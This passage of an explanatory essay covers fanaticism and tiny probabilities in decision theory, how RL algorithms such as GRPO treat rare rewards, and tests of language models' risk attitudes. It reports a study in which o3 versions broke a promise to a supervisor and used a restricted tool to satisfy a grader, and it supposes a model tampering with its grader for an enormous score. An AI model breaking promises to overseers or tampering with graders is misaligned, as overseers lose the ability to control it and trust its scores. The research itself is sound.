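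This is worse than fanaticism, because the agent cannot rank its options at all, so it can't even prefer the long shot. De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this problem. The agent could care about something other than its perceptions, have a utility function that no program can compute, consider fewer hypotheses, or have bounded utility, which he thinks may be the simplest. No real agent considers every computable hypothesis, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real agents. But if an agent tried to approximate this ideal, its estimates could change wildly as it considered more hypotheses.

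### The devil's trades

The arguments for fanaticism don't assume that we should maximize expected value. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and makes it 0.1 percent less likely. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10^21.

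The argument's first premise is that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight decrease in its probability. Its second is transitivity, which means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Together they imply fanaticism, because enough slight decreases can bring the probability as close to zero as we like. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory is reckless (their word for fanatical), timid (sometimes no increase in the payoff makes up for a slight decrease in probability) or non-transitive.

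Few people want to give up transitivity, although the philosopher Larry Temkin has argued for doing so. Most opponents of fanaticism accept timidity instead. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, admits that he sees nothing obviously wrong with timidity apart from its clash with intuition.

Beckstead and Thomas try to show that timidity is harder to accept than it looks. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. We could swap it for one with the same chance of winning that saves 10,000, except that in 1 percent of winning cases a fault occurs and it saves only 999. The next swap raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such swaps, the raffle saves nobody if there is a fault, so it has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. If no number of lives could make up for the drop from 10 to 9.9 percent, then at least one of these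 swaps was not an improvement. Yet each swap multiplies the lives saved by ten in 99 percent of winning cases and saves one fewer life in the rest.

### What happens elsewhere

Wilkinson's main arguments rely on things that our choices cannot affect and on a principle called stochastic dominance. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Even most critics of expected value accept this principle.

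Kosonen's survey *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a simple version of the argument that fits option B. Suppose the payoffs are happy lives, and a distant planet has an unknown number of them. There is a one-in-a-million chance that it has none, and otherwise every number from 1 to 1,999,999 is equally likely. Suppose also that B pays out if and only if the planet has none. The total number of lives then has the following probabilities.

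| Total number of lives | Probability if we choose A | Probability if we choose B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | about 0.5 in a million |
| Each number from 2 to 1,999,999 | about 0.5 in a million | about 0.5 in a million |
| 2,000,000 | about 0.5 in a million | 1 in a million |

Choosing B instead of A only moves a probability of about 0.5 in a million from the worst total to the best. B therefore stochastically dominates A when we include the planet in the total. If the planet is irrelevant because we cannot affect it, B must also be better without it. The same construction works for any probability, as long as the prize is large enough. With these odds, it works for any prize above 1,000,000, which is also when B's expected value exceeds A's.

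In Wilkinson's version, the background is independent of the gamble and has very heavy tails. He notes that anyone who rejects fanaticism but accepts stochastic dominance may have to let their choice depend on how uncertain they are about life in ancient Egypt. He also imagines a case where the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley and years of research could resolve it. Whatever the research found, an opponent of fanaticism would conclude that the gamble was no better than the sure thing. But until the research is done, accepting stochastic dominance commits them to judging the gamble better.

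This second argument, which Wilkinson calls the Indology objection, needs two further premises. Background independence means that adding the same known amount to every outcome never changes a ranking. Negative reflection means that if one option wouldn't be better than another no matter what we learned, it isn't better now. It also matters that the background is independent of B's outcome, because in the table's version, learning how many lives the planet has would also reveal whether B had won.

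Wilkinson also presents a dilemma for anyone who holds that no prize with a one-in-a-million chance is better than a sure payoff of 1. If some such prize is better than a smaller sure payoff, say 0.001, then multiplying all the payoffs by 1,000 changes the ranking, although the two choices have the same structure. If no such prize is better than any sure payoff, however small, then there must be a sharp cut-off somewhere between one in a million and certainty. Even an astronomical prize with a probability just below the cut-off would be no better than a tiny payoff with a probability just above it.

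### How far the arguments go

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that some of these premises conflict. Separability, the principle that we can ignore whatever we cannot affect, contradicts stochastic dominance when applied to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

His example uses the St Petersburg game, with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a worse game with prizes of 1, 3, 7 and so on at the same probabilities. By separability, playing the better game both here and in a distant galaxy should beat playing the worse game in both places. Suppose one series of coin tosses determines the better game's prize, w, in both places, and one more coin decides which of the two worse games pays 1 and which pays 2w − 1. Each worse game still has the correct odds, but together they always pay 2w. Two copies of the better game pay the same total, so playing them cannot be better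 than playing the two worse games.

Negative reflection causes similar trouble for fanatics. A fanatic prefers the St Petersburg game to any finite payoff. Suppose a second game adds 1 to every prize. Whatever it pays will be finite, so the fanatic would rather play the original game than have that payoff. Negative reflection then implies that the second game isn't better than the original, even though it stochastically dominates it.

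Kosonen describes how to exploit this. Someone who holds the second game knows that, once they see the result, they will pay 100 dollars to exchange it for the original game. To prevent that trade, they pay 50 dollars now to commit to keeping what they have. They could have kept it for free by turning down every offer.

Separability survives in a narrower form that covers only background events independent of the gamble. Kosonen reports that Wilkinson defended this form in a 2024 paper, and that together with stochastic dominance it still implies fanaticism. She regards the debate as inconclusive, partly because people disagree about whether lessons from infinite games apply to finite ones. Russell finds neither of the arguments he examines persuasive in its original form, but says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

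His objections don't affect the argument from the devil's trades, which relies on neither separability nor reflection. So an opponent of fanaticism still has to say which trade to refuse. The intuition that fanaticism is absurd may not be enough on its own, because people can overlook large differences between small probabilities, which makes them poor judges of what tiny probabilities are worth. Wilkinson cites research in which mock jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million.

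### Bounded utility

If utility has a ceiling, an agent close to that ceiling gains almost nothing from a larger prize, so it eventually refuses the devil's trades. Such an agent also rejects background independence. The agent from the previous section, whose utility for a payoff x is x/(x + 1,000), shows the drawback. It strongly prefers A to B when the payoffs add to an existing total of zero, but it prefers B when that total is more than about two million, because its utility function is close enough to a straight line there. If the total includes happy lives on distant planets, the agent has to estimate how many there are before it can choose, and so does anyone trying to predict its choice.

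A defender could reply that utility should depend only on the difference the agent makes, though Beckstead and Thomas cite objections to this from Greaves and colleagues. Russell's result offers a better defence. If full separability contradicts stochastic dominance, everyone who accepts dominance has to let distant events matter in some cases. Beckstead and Thomas might accept modest violations of separability, but they consider these too dramatic.

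Bounded utility can also make an agent extremely cautious at ordinary odds. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life already give an agent close to its maximum utility. In one coin flip, heads gives 10^10 happy years and tails gives an hour of misery. In another, heads gives 10^80 happy years and tails gives an hour and one second of misery. The agent may choose the first flip to avoid a 50% chance of one extra second of misery.

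An agent with capped utility can still chase long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that past generations lived in misery and hid it. If the past was good, total value is already near the cap, so further improvements add little utility. The agent may therefore pass up a benefit to everyone alive in favour of one that would help only a few people, and only if past generations were in fact miserable.

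A floor on utility creates a more dangerous problem, because an agent near the floor would accept an arbitrarily larger catastrophe in exchange for a slightly lower chance of catastrophe. Utility functions without a floor, such as exponential (CARA) utility, avoid this, but by de Blanc's theorem their expected utility is either undefined or minus infinity.

Defenders of bounded utility can point out that the standard axioms for expected utility typically require bounds, as Kosonen notes, so bounds aren't an arbitrary fix. However, the axioms don't determine how high the bound should be.

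### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have defended versions of this idea. The simplest version depends too much on how finely we describe the outcomes. For example, in a raffle with ten million different prizes, an agent that ignored every chance below one in a million would ignore every possible result.

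Beckstead and Thomas suggest a fix they call tail discounting. The agent ignores the best and worst outcomes of each gamble, up to a small total probability, except to break ties. The rule satisfies stochastic dominance and background independence, so it can avoid the Indology objection only by violating negative reflection. It also agrees with expected value in most ordinary choices.

However, ignoring chances below a threshold creates the sharp cut-off in Wilkinson's dilemma. If a chance of creating 10^80 good lives falls just below the threshold, the agent treats it as no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above the threshold, of creating one. The agent will also still gamble on long shots above the threshold. For example, if it ignores chances below 0.00001, it will give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize.

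An agent that applies the threshold to one decision at a time is easy to exploit. Suppose it ignores chances below one in a million, and someone offers it a cent to accept a one-in-two-million risk of being destroyed. It will accept, and if it takes the same deal a million times, it can earn up to 10,000 dollars but has a 39 percent chance of being destroyed. The agent could avoid this by judging the whole series as one choice, since the combined risk is far above the threshold. But then it needs to know how many offers are coming, and its choice depends on which decisions it groups together.

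Defenders have also tried to make the threshold less arbitrary. The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) argues that some probabilities are so small that they violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but admits that the exact threshold remains somewhat arbitrary. Kosonen describes a different approach, explored by Hong in a 2024 paper, in which the agent first rules out whatever it knows won't happen and then maximizes expected utility. This avoids a numerical threshold, but it is unclear whether someone who has been told that B pays off one time in a million can know that it won't.

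### Penalizing claims of special influence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed changing the probabilities instead of the decision rule. If N people exist, only a handful can be solely responsible for what happens to all N, so the chance that a given person is in that position is about 1/N. When the mugger raises the number of lives at stake, the probability falls in proportion, so his offer becomes no more attractive. Someone who takes this approach can accept every premise in the arguments for fanaticism and still deny that they justify accepting the mugger's offer.

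*Pascal's Muggle* describes what can happen when someone assigns tiny prior probabilities to claims about affecting enormous numbers of people. A mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, but his victim still refuses to believe that he can save 10^(10^100) people. Overcoming such a small prior probability would take about 10^100 bits of evidence, more than any human could receive. Later, a colleague finds simple equations that perfectly explain dark energy. The victim has to reject them too, because they imply that our descendants could create that many people.

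Yudkowsky thinks the penalty may be less harmful than this suggests. If the torn sky makes the mugger's story a billion times more likely, the expected number of lives saved rises from about one to about a billion, so the victim should pay even while almost certain the mugger is lying. The penalty also still lets us believe in large but ordinary stakes. If the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, he puts the prior probability of being among the early humans who determine its fate at around 10^(−68). Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which our eyes supply in a fraction of a second.

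The penalty alone still leaves the agent open to exploitation. If the mugger offers to save N lives for five dollars, the agent expects to save one life. If he offers to save N/500 lives for a penny, the probability is 500 times higher and the agent again expects to save one life, so it pays the penny. Yudkowsky therefore combines Hanson's penalty with the penalty for complexity, which he thinks would also make the expected utilities converge.

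A deeper objection is that probabilities should describe the world, and it isn't obvious why large opportunities should be rare in exactly this way. Yudkowsky can make sense of the combined penalty only by supposing a speculative multiverse in which each universe's share of reality is divided among its parts. He also argues that an agent that sees a torn sky should question its original probabilities, not just update them mechanically. He presented the proposal as the best he had and called the problem "wide-open".

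### Relying on stochastic dominance alone

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2020) proposed a much more permissive view. As Kosonen summarizes it, an agent is rational as long as its preferences satisfy stochastic dominance. Neither A nor B dominates the other when considered in isolation, because A is more likely to pay at least 1 and B is more likely to pay more than 1. Either choice is therefore rational, and so is refusing any of the devil's trades.

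This permits very odd choices. An agent could choose a sure payoff of 1 over a 99.9 percent chance of a billion. It could also give up the sure 1 for a one-in-a-billion chance of 1.01.

The defence is that real choices never occur in isolation. An agent that cares about the total amount of good in the world is already uncertain about most of that total. Given enough background uncertainty, an option with higher expected utility stochastically dominates the alternative, as B did when we included the planet. It takes more uncertainty for a long shot to dominate than for an ordinary bet, so the view can require sensible bets while leaving many long shots optional.

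It cannot make all of them optional, because with enough uncertainty stochastic dominance sometimes requires the fanatical choice. Whether an agent must take B then depends on how uncertain it is about events it cannot affect, and Wilkinson finds this dependence absurd. When the uncertainty is too small to require B, an agent that respects stochastic dominance could choose either A or B.

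## Does training on expected reward actually teach an agent to take long shots?

An agent that knows the odds can calculate that option B is worth 2 on average. Most trained agents have to learn this from experience, and they win nothing nearly every time they choose option B.

### Estimating the mean from episodes

Policy-gradient methods are a family of training algorithms that includes PPO. They run the current policy, record which actions earned reward, and adjust the policy's parameters to make those actions more likely. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Suppose an agent has a single parameter, the log-odds of choosing B, and p is the corresponding probability. After an episode with reward R, REINFORCE changes the log-odds by

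η · R · (1 − p) if the agent chose B

−η · R · p if the agent chose A

The learning rate η sets the step size. Davis and Recht (2025) explain in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that such updates work because, averaged over all the episodes the policy could produce, they point in the direction that raises expected reward. For our agent the average update is η · p · (1 − p) · (2 − 1), which is positive, so it favours B.

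But a training run contains only a finite sample of those episodes. If the agent always takes B, 10,000 episodes have about a 1 percent chance of including the jackpot. Without it, the estimated mean is 0. If it appears once, the estimate is 200, a hundred times too high. A run of a million episodes has a 63 percent chance of including at least one jackpot, but only a 37 percent chance of including exactly one, which gives the correct estimate of 2. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 100 million episodes.

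Training makes the problem worse, because each time the agent chooses A, it earns 1 and becomes a little less likely to choose B. With a learning rate of 0.1 and even odds at the start, it would choose B only about 125 times in a million episodes, so its chance of ever seeing the jackpot is about one in 8,000. If it does win the jackpot, that one episode raises the log-odds of B by at least 100,000. From then on the agent always chooses B, and its losses never correct this, because an episode without reward doesn't change its policy.

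The updates are right on average, but almost every training run produces an agent that takes A. A rare run produces one that takes B forever.

An agent that ignores rare jackpots also ignores rare disasters, for the same reason, so ignoring jackpots doesn't make it cautious. Suppose option C pays 2 every time, except for a one-in-a-million chance of losing 2,000,000. Its mean is about 0, so an agent that maximized expected return would choose A. But an agent that has tried C 10,000 times has a 99 percent chance of having seen only 2s, in which case it will have learned to prefer C.

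### How common engineering changes the objective

Developers usually adjust the plain update rule to make training more stable, and some of these adjustments also change which option the agent learns to prefer.

An early example is DQN, which DeepMind researchers trained on Atari games in 2013. Scores differ enormously between games, so the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, which let them use the same learning rate throughout. Under this rule A is still worth 1, but B is worth only 0.000001, however large the prize. Without discounting, a jackpot split into 2,000,000 rewards of 1 would keep its full value, because the rule applies to each reward separately. With γ at 0.99, however, rewards of at most 1 per step add up to at most 100, so B would be worth at most 0.0001 even if the jackpot were split up.

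PPO and its relatives also limit how far one batch of data can move the policy. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes the usual form of this limit. The objective multiplies each action's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than expected, by its density ratio, how many times more likely the action is under the new policy than under the old one. For an action that did well, the objective stops rising once this ratio passes a cap, often 1.2. A jackpot can therefore push the agent towards B only until B is about 20 percent more likely than before, although a single large step can overshoot. An agent that takes B 1 percent of the time would need about 22 batches that each contain a jackpot to reach 50 percent, even if the batches in between had no effect.

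The most drastic change comes from a method that many developers use to train language models to reason, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers, and the advantage of each answer is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

In a group of 64 attempts with one jackpot of size J and 63 zeros, the mean reward is J/64 and the standard deviation is J·√63/64. Subtracting the mean from J and dividing by the standard deviation gives the jackpot an advantage of √63, or about 7.9. J cancels out, so a prize of 2,000,000 has the same effect as a prize of 2.

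Suppose half of the 64 attempts take A and half take B. About one group in 31,250 contains a jackpot. In all the others, each attempt that takes A has an advantage of 1 and each that takes B has an advantage of −1. The table gives the average push on the log-odds of B, calculated as in REINFORCE but with the advantage in place of the reward. It also includes Dr. GRPO, a variant proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

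| Method | Push from an ordinary group | Push from a group with a jackpot | Average over many groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.5 towards A | 0.06 towards B | 0.5 towards A |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.25 towards A | 15,625 towards B | 0.25 towards B |

With GRPO, a group containing a jackpot changes the agent's policy less than an ordinary group does, so the agent learns to take A no matter how large the prize is. Dr. GRPO restores the preference for B on average, but it brings back the sampling problem, since the agent sees tens of thousands of ordinary groups for each jackpot.

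Bay and Yearick (2026) confirm in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the division is what changes the objective. Subtracting the group's mean is harmless because it is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each answer with the average of the others.

Developers mostly use GRPO with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The division then affects how much weight each prompt gets. Davis and Recht show that plain REINFORCE maximizes the average probability of success, while GRPO comes close to maximizing the average of arcsin √p, where p is now the probability of answering a prompt correctly. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, so a small rise in p counts about five times as much at 1 percent as at 50 percent. The best policy for a single prompt is still to answer correctly, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such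 transformation to the plain average. When payoffs differ in size, as in the table, the division can change the best policy itself.

The extra weight on hard prompts helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. When all the answers in a group are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick calculate that this happens to 44 percent of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. They also give a formula for the group size needed for the average update to come within 5 percent of its ideal size. A prompt with a 50 percent success rate needs 11 answers, and one with a 5 percent success rate needs 69. For a success rate of one in a million, their approximation gives about 2.5 million answers, but they warn that this estimate is too low for such extreme cases.

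### Learning from events that almost never happen

One way around the sampling problem is to make the rare event common during training and correct for it afterwards. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) developed this idea in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* for events the agent doesn't control, such as a gust of wind that topples a robot. They assume that developers know the event's true probability and can raise it in a simulator. The learning algorithm then multiplies each outcome by its true probability divided by its simulated probability, a technique called importance sampling.

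In the running example, we could let B win half the time in the simulator. Each win then counts as 2,000,000 × 0.000001 / 0.5 = 4, so the average is still 2, but the standard deviation falls from about 2,000 to 2. After 10,000 episodes, the standard error is 0.02, compared with 20 under ordinary sampling.

Frank and colleagues' algorithm also learns how often to simulate the event, in proportion to how much it contributes to the value of each state. They tested it on small random environments with a one-in-1,000 event that carried a reward of about 10,000. The standard method did worse even with 2,300 times as much data, enough for a 90 percent chance of seeing the event at each of its steps. In a second test, the agent estimated the value of a ten-city telecommunications network in which each link failed about once every four years. The algorithm learned to simulate a failure of each link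 about every 54 days. Its estimates soon stabilized, while the standard method's varied widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

Under these assumptions, the method is useful when the probability of an event is known but its consequences are hard to work out, as with a failed link in a large network. Anyone who knows both the chance and the size of B's jackpot can multiply them instead. The method also can't find a jackpot that isn't in the simulator.

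Later work relaxes some of these restrictions. Frank and colleagues only estimated the value of a fixed policy, but *FIRE* (2022) uses the same correction in an algorithm that learns which actions to take in computer networks, where failures are rare but costly. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for estimating how likely an autonomous system is to fail. They learn how to change the odds at each step of a simulation, depending on the state, so that failures occur more often. On a control task, they were more accurate than several existing methods.

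Some rare events are also easier to learn about because they happen in stages. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimated value of each state using the estimated value of the next one, so it can combine pieces of different episodes. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that a version of this method can estimate very small quantities far more efficiently than averaging the outcomes of whole episodes.

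If B's jackpot required six successes in a row, each with a probability of one in ten, an agent could estimate B's value to within about 23 percent from 1,000 trials of each stage, even if no trial went through all six. Averaging over whole episodes would take about 19 million episodes to reach the same accuracy. The actual option B has only one stage, so the technique wouldn't help.

### Agents that calculate expectations

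All of these methods learn values from outcomes. A planner instead uses an explicit model of what each action could lead to, and multiplies payoffs by their probabilities before it acts. If it maximizes expected return and its model has the correct odds, it will take option B at the first opportunity, even if it has never observed a win.

A planner's choice depends on the accuracy of its model, and small probabilities are hard to learn. Suppose a planner knows the size of the prize but not the odds, and starts by treating every possible probability of winning as equally likely. After 10,000 losses, it would estimate the chance of winning at one in 10,002 and value B at about 200. An agent that averaged its winnings over the same 10,000 episodes would value B at 0. The two agents would make opposite choices after the same experience, even though each maximizes its estimate of expected return.

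Training can also produce an agent that behaves as if it were calculating expected return. In meta-training, developers train an agent with a memory on many tasks, so that it learns to work out which task it is facing. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022), the agent becomes Bayes-optimal if this training fully succeeds. It then acts as if it held beliefs about the current task, updated them correctly, and chose the action with the highest expected return, which makes it risk-neutral in reward.

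Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this with pairs of urns, each holding ten marbles. A green marble gave a reward of 1, a red one −1 and a white one 0. The agent chose an urn and received the reward for one marble drawn from it at random. In the tests, one urn held only white marbles and the other held one of the 66 possible mixtures. A risk-neutral agent should choose the mixed urn whenever it has more green marbles than red. Agents with standard training came close to this when they could see what the urns contained, but they were not fully risk-neutral. The researchers suspect that the cause was either noise in training or a known tendency of such algorithms to overestimate values, but they didn't investigate further.

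An agent that has learned to combine stated odds with stated payoffs could act on a jackpot it has never seen, as a planner can. The urn results don't show that it would, because the rarest marble was one in ten and no reward was larger than 1. Option B would be far outside anything these agents saw in training.

The same experiments show how easily training can change an agent's attitude to risk. Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the simulator so that outcomes the agent valued highly came up more or less often than the true odds implied. Agents became risk-seeking when these outcomes were too frequent in training and risk-averse when they were too rare. In a pilot version, the simulator drew two outcomes each time and kept either the one the agent valued more or the one it valued less, and even this made the agents' attitudes to risk too extreme. Developers who train on an unrepresentative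 set of lucky or unlucky episodes might unintentionally produce a similar bias.

A Bayes-optimal agent treats a guess about a long shot's odds the same way as a well-measured probability. To change this, the researchers trained 20 agents on familiar marbles and then trained another agent to act on how much those 20 agreed. This agent avoided urns containing a colour it had never seen if unfamiliar marbles had carried negative rewards in training, and sought out such urns if unfamiliar marbles had carried positive rewards.

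### Does a trained system want reward at all?

The training objective doesn't determine what the finished system prefers. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three proposals for what might drive a highly capable system. It might pursue reward for its own sake, follow a collection of habits that reward has shaped, or have some almost arbitrary long-term goal, and it could score equally well in training in all three cases.

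In a well-known example, developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when the developers moved the coin, the agent ignored it. An agent like this has no estimate of the coin's value that would rise if the coin were worth more. Similarly, an agent that took A throughout training may have a habit of taking the sure thing, and raising B's prize might not change its choice.

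The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* objects that the habit view is too general, because meta-training can produce an agent that runs its own learning algorithm, which may pursue reward. Grau-Moya and colleagues' agents receive their most recent reward as an input, so they have the information such an algorithm would need.

Some direct evidence now comes from language models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described an automated grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. In the test, a model promised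 a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then could not finish its task without it.

A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In tests of coding style, the model's sensitivity to the grader also tended to grow during training, while its sensitivity to other authorities changed much less. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend more on what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish between a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to something else. They also think reward-seeking can vary with the situation, so a model may take graders into account in coding tasks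 and follow other habits in conversation.

Suppose a model that tries to score well with its grader has to choose between A, a prudent option, and B, a riskier one with a higher average payoff in dollars. It will choose B if it believes the grader rewards the highest average payoff, and A if it believes the grader rewards prudence. Neither choice is a gamble to the model, because it expects a good score either way. To predict what it will do with money, we would need to know what it believes about the grader, and its attitude to risk might not matter.

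A gamble on reward itself, such as a small chance of tampering with the grader and receiving a score of 2,000,000, would be different. If every score in training lay between 0 and 1, a model that values reward in proportion to its size would have behaved identically to one that places no extra value on reward above 1. Only the first would have a reason to try for the enormous score, and we couldn't tell from the training records which one we had.

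## How do current language models choose between gambles?

We can't learn from training records what a model would do with a long shot, so researchers have offered language models gambles directly. Most of these are coin flips for imaginary prizes, which makes them very different from option B. But they show whether a model ranks gambles by average payoff, and what makes it stop.

### Finding a model's certainty equivalent

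The most detailed tests come from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a coin flip that pays 20 tokens or nothing. The tokens are imaginary points with no stated use. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15, and the researchers offered each amount 50 times. They then fitted a curve to the share of answers that took the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which this share reaches half. The gamble pays 10 on average, but a risk-neutral model has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 if it gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when the options tie at 10.

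Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, GPT-5.1 reached 9.29, and GPT-5.6 came out at 9.49. GPT-4.1 would have given up about two tokens to avoid the risk, while GPT-5.6 would have given up none. OpenAI's smaller models moved toward risk neutrality less steadily. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly risk-seeking at 10.02, and GPT-5.4 nano was clearly risk-averse at 7.06, but every size of GPT-5.6 came within half a token of neutrality.

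*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 took 99 percent of the gambles whose average payoff was higher than a sure option's and 3 percent of those whose average payoff was lower. The older GPT-4o-mini took 83 and 54 percent, respectively. When the average payoff equaled the sure option's, GPT-5.2 gambled 28 percent of the time, so it seems to prefer certainty in a tie.

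### Why newer models give steadier answers

A real preference shouldn't depend on which option comes first in the prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the order of the options, the answer format, the wording, and whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time. These changes moved the certainty equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6 by less than 0.2 tokens, excluding the 20% of rewordings with the most extreme results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the least steady of the four, with shifts of 0.4 to 1.5 tokens.

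The researchers think newer models are more consistent because they more often calculate the expected value and act on it. That calculation gives the same answer however someone words the question. In line with this, OpenAI's early models came closer to risk neutrality when they explained their reasoning before answering, or saw all the sure amounts at once.

Older models could also calculate expected value. In 13,538 answers where old and new models chose the option with the lower average, most models stated an expected value at least 93 percent of the time, and it was rarely wrong. Older models more often set it aside because of the story around the gamble. Among answers in which models chose the option with the higher average, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's explanation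 may not reflect how it reached its choice.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) also reports that models with more consistent choices come closer to maximizing expected value. The researchers gave 20 models three pairs of options, such as a sure 3,500 against an 80 percent chance of 5,000, and presented each pair both as gains and as losses. The choices of leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of an agent that maximizes expected payoff, and hardly changed when the researchers swapped the order of the options or turned gains into losses. For leading conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5, and both changes made a large difference.

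In the same study, versions of open models trained for mathematical reasoning chose much more like the expected-payoff agent than conversational versions did. In the Olmo family, this was already true after the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates worked examples. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, made no systematic difference. The models' risk neutrality may therefore come from learning how to solve expected-payoff problems, not from being trained to maximize their own average reward.

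Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This moved conversational models' choices much further from maximizing expected payoff, but moved those of leading reasoning models only moderately. The change in format would matter far more with option B, because a list of 100 past payoffs would almost certainly contain only zeros.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025), however, found a reasoning model's choices less orderly. The study fitted utility functions to the choices of six small open models. The best function predicted 94 percent of one instruction-following model's choices, but only 60 percent of those of a reasoning model of the same size. Part of the difference may arise because some of the gambles had equal average payoffs, which give an expected-value maximizer no reason to prefer either option. The study also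 showed that further training can be used to shift a model's attitude to risk.

A model can also be steady under rewording without being risk-neutral. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, the low outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing. Models tended to avoid these gambles, and rewording moved their certainty equivalents by only 1 to 6 percent of the gap between the two payoffs, compared with 15 to 24 percent in scenarios where the model had to judge how bad the low outcome was. The researchers tentatively conclude that a model is steady when a single rule clearly applies, whether that rule is to maximize the average or never to risk crossing a threshold.

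### Caution grows with the stakes

Models that are risk-neutral about tokens are not risk-neutral about large sums of money. In another test, the gamble had even odds of paying half or one and a half times its average payoff, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below the average.

| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
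|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average. The prompt stated the average, so an arithmetic error doesn't explain this caution. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 percent of risk neutrality at every stake.

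For comparison, an agent that averaged the square root of its payoff would discount these gambles by 7 percent. An agent that averaged the logarithm would discount them by 13 percent, and one that averaged −1/payoff would discount them by 25 percent. At 10 million dollars, the four models' discounts fall roughly in this range. But each of these functions gives the same discount at every stake, so none of them fits a model that becomes more cautious as the stakes rise.

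Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why the models become more cautious as stakes rise. The models may have learned this from their training text, since people do the same, or safety training may have taught them to be careful when the consequences are large. Either way, someone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol only on small sums would wrongly conclude that it is risk-neutral about money in general.

### Who receives the payoff, and what it is

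The researchers also told the models who would receive the tokens. Five of the nine models they tested chose differently depending on the answer.

| Model | Tokens for itself | Tokens for a person | Tokens for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

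All five were most cautious on behalf of a person. GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B stayed near 9.5 whoever benefited.

In a further test, the prompt said the tokens would determine how many extra processors an AI would get, how strongly its developers would steer it towards helpful behaviour, or how many dollars a person would receive. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards caution. GPT-5.6 Sol again didn't respond.

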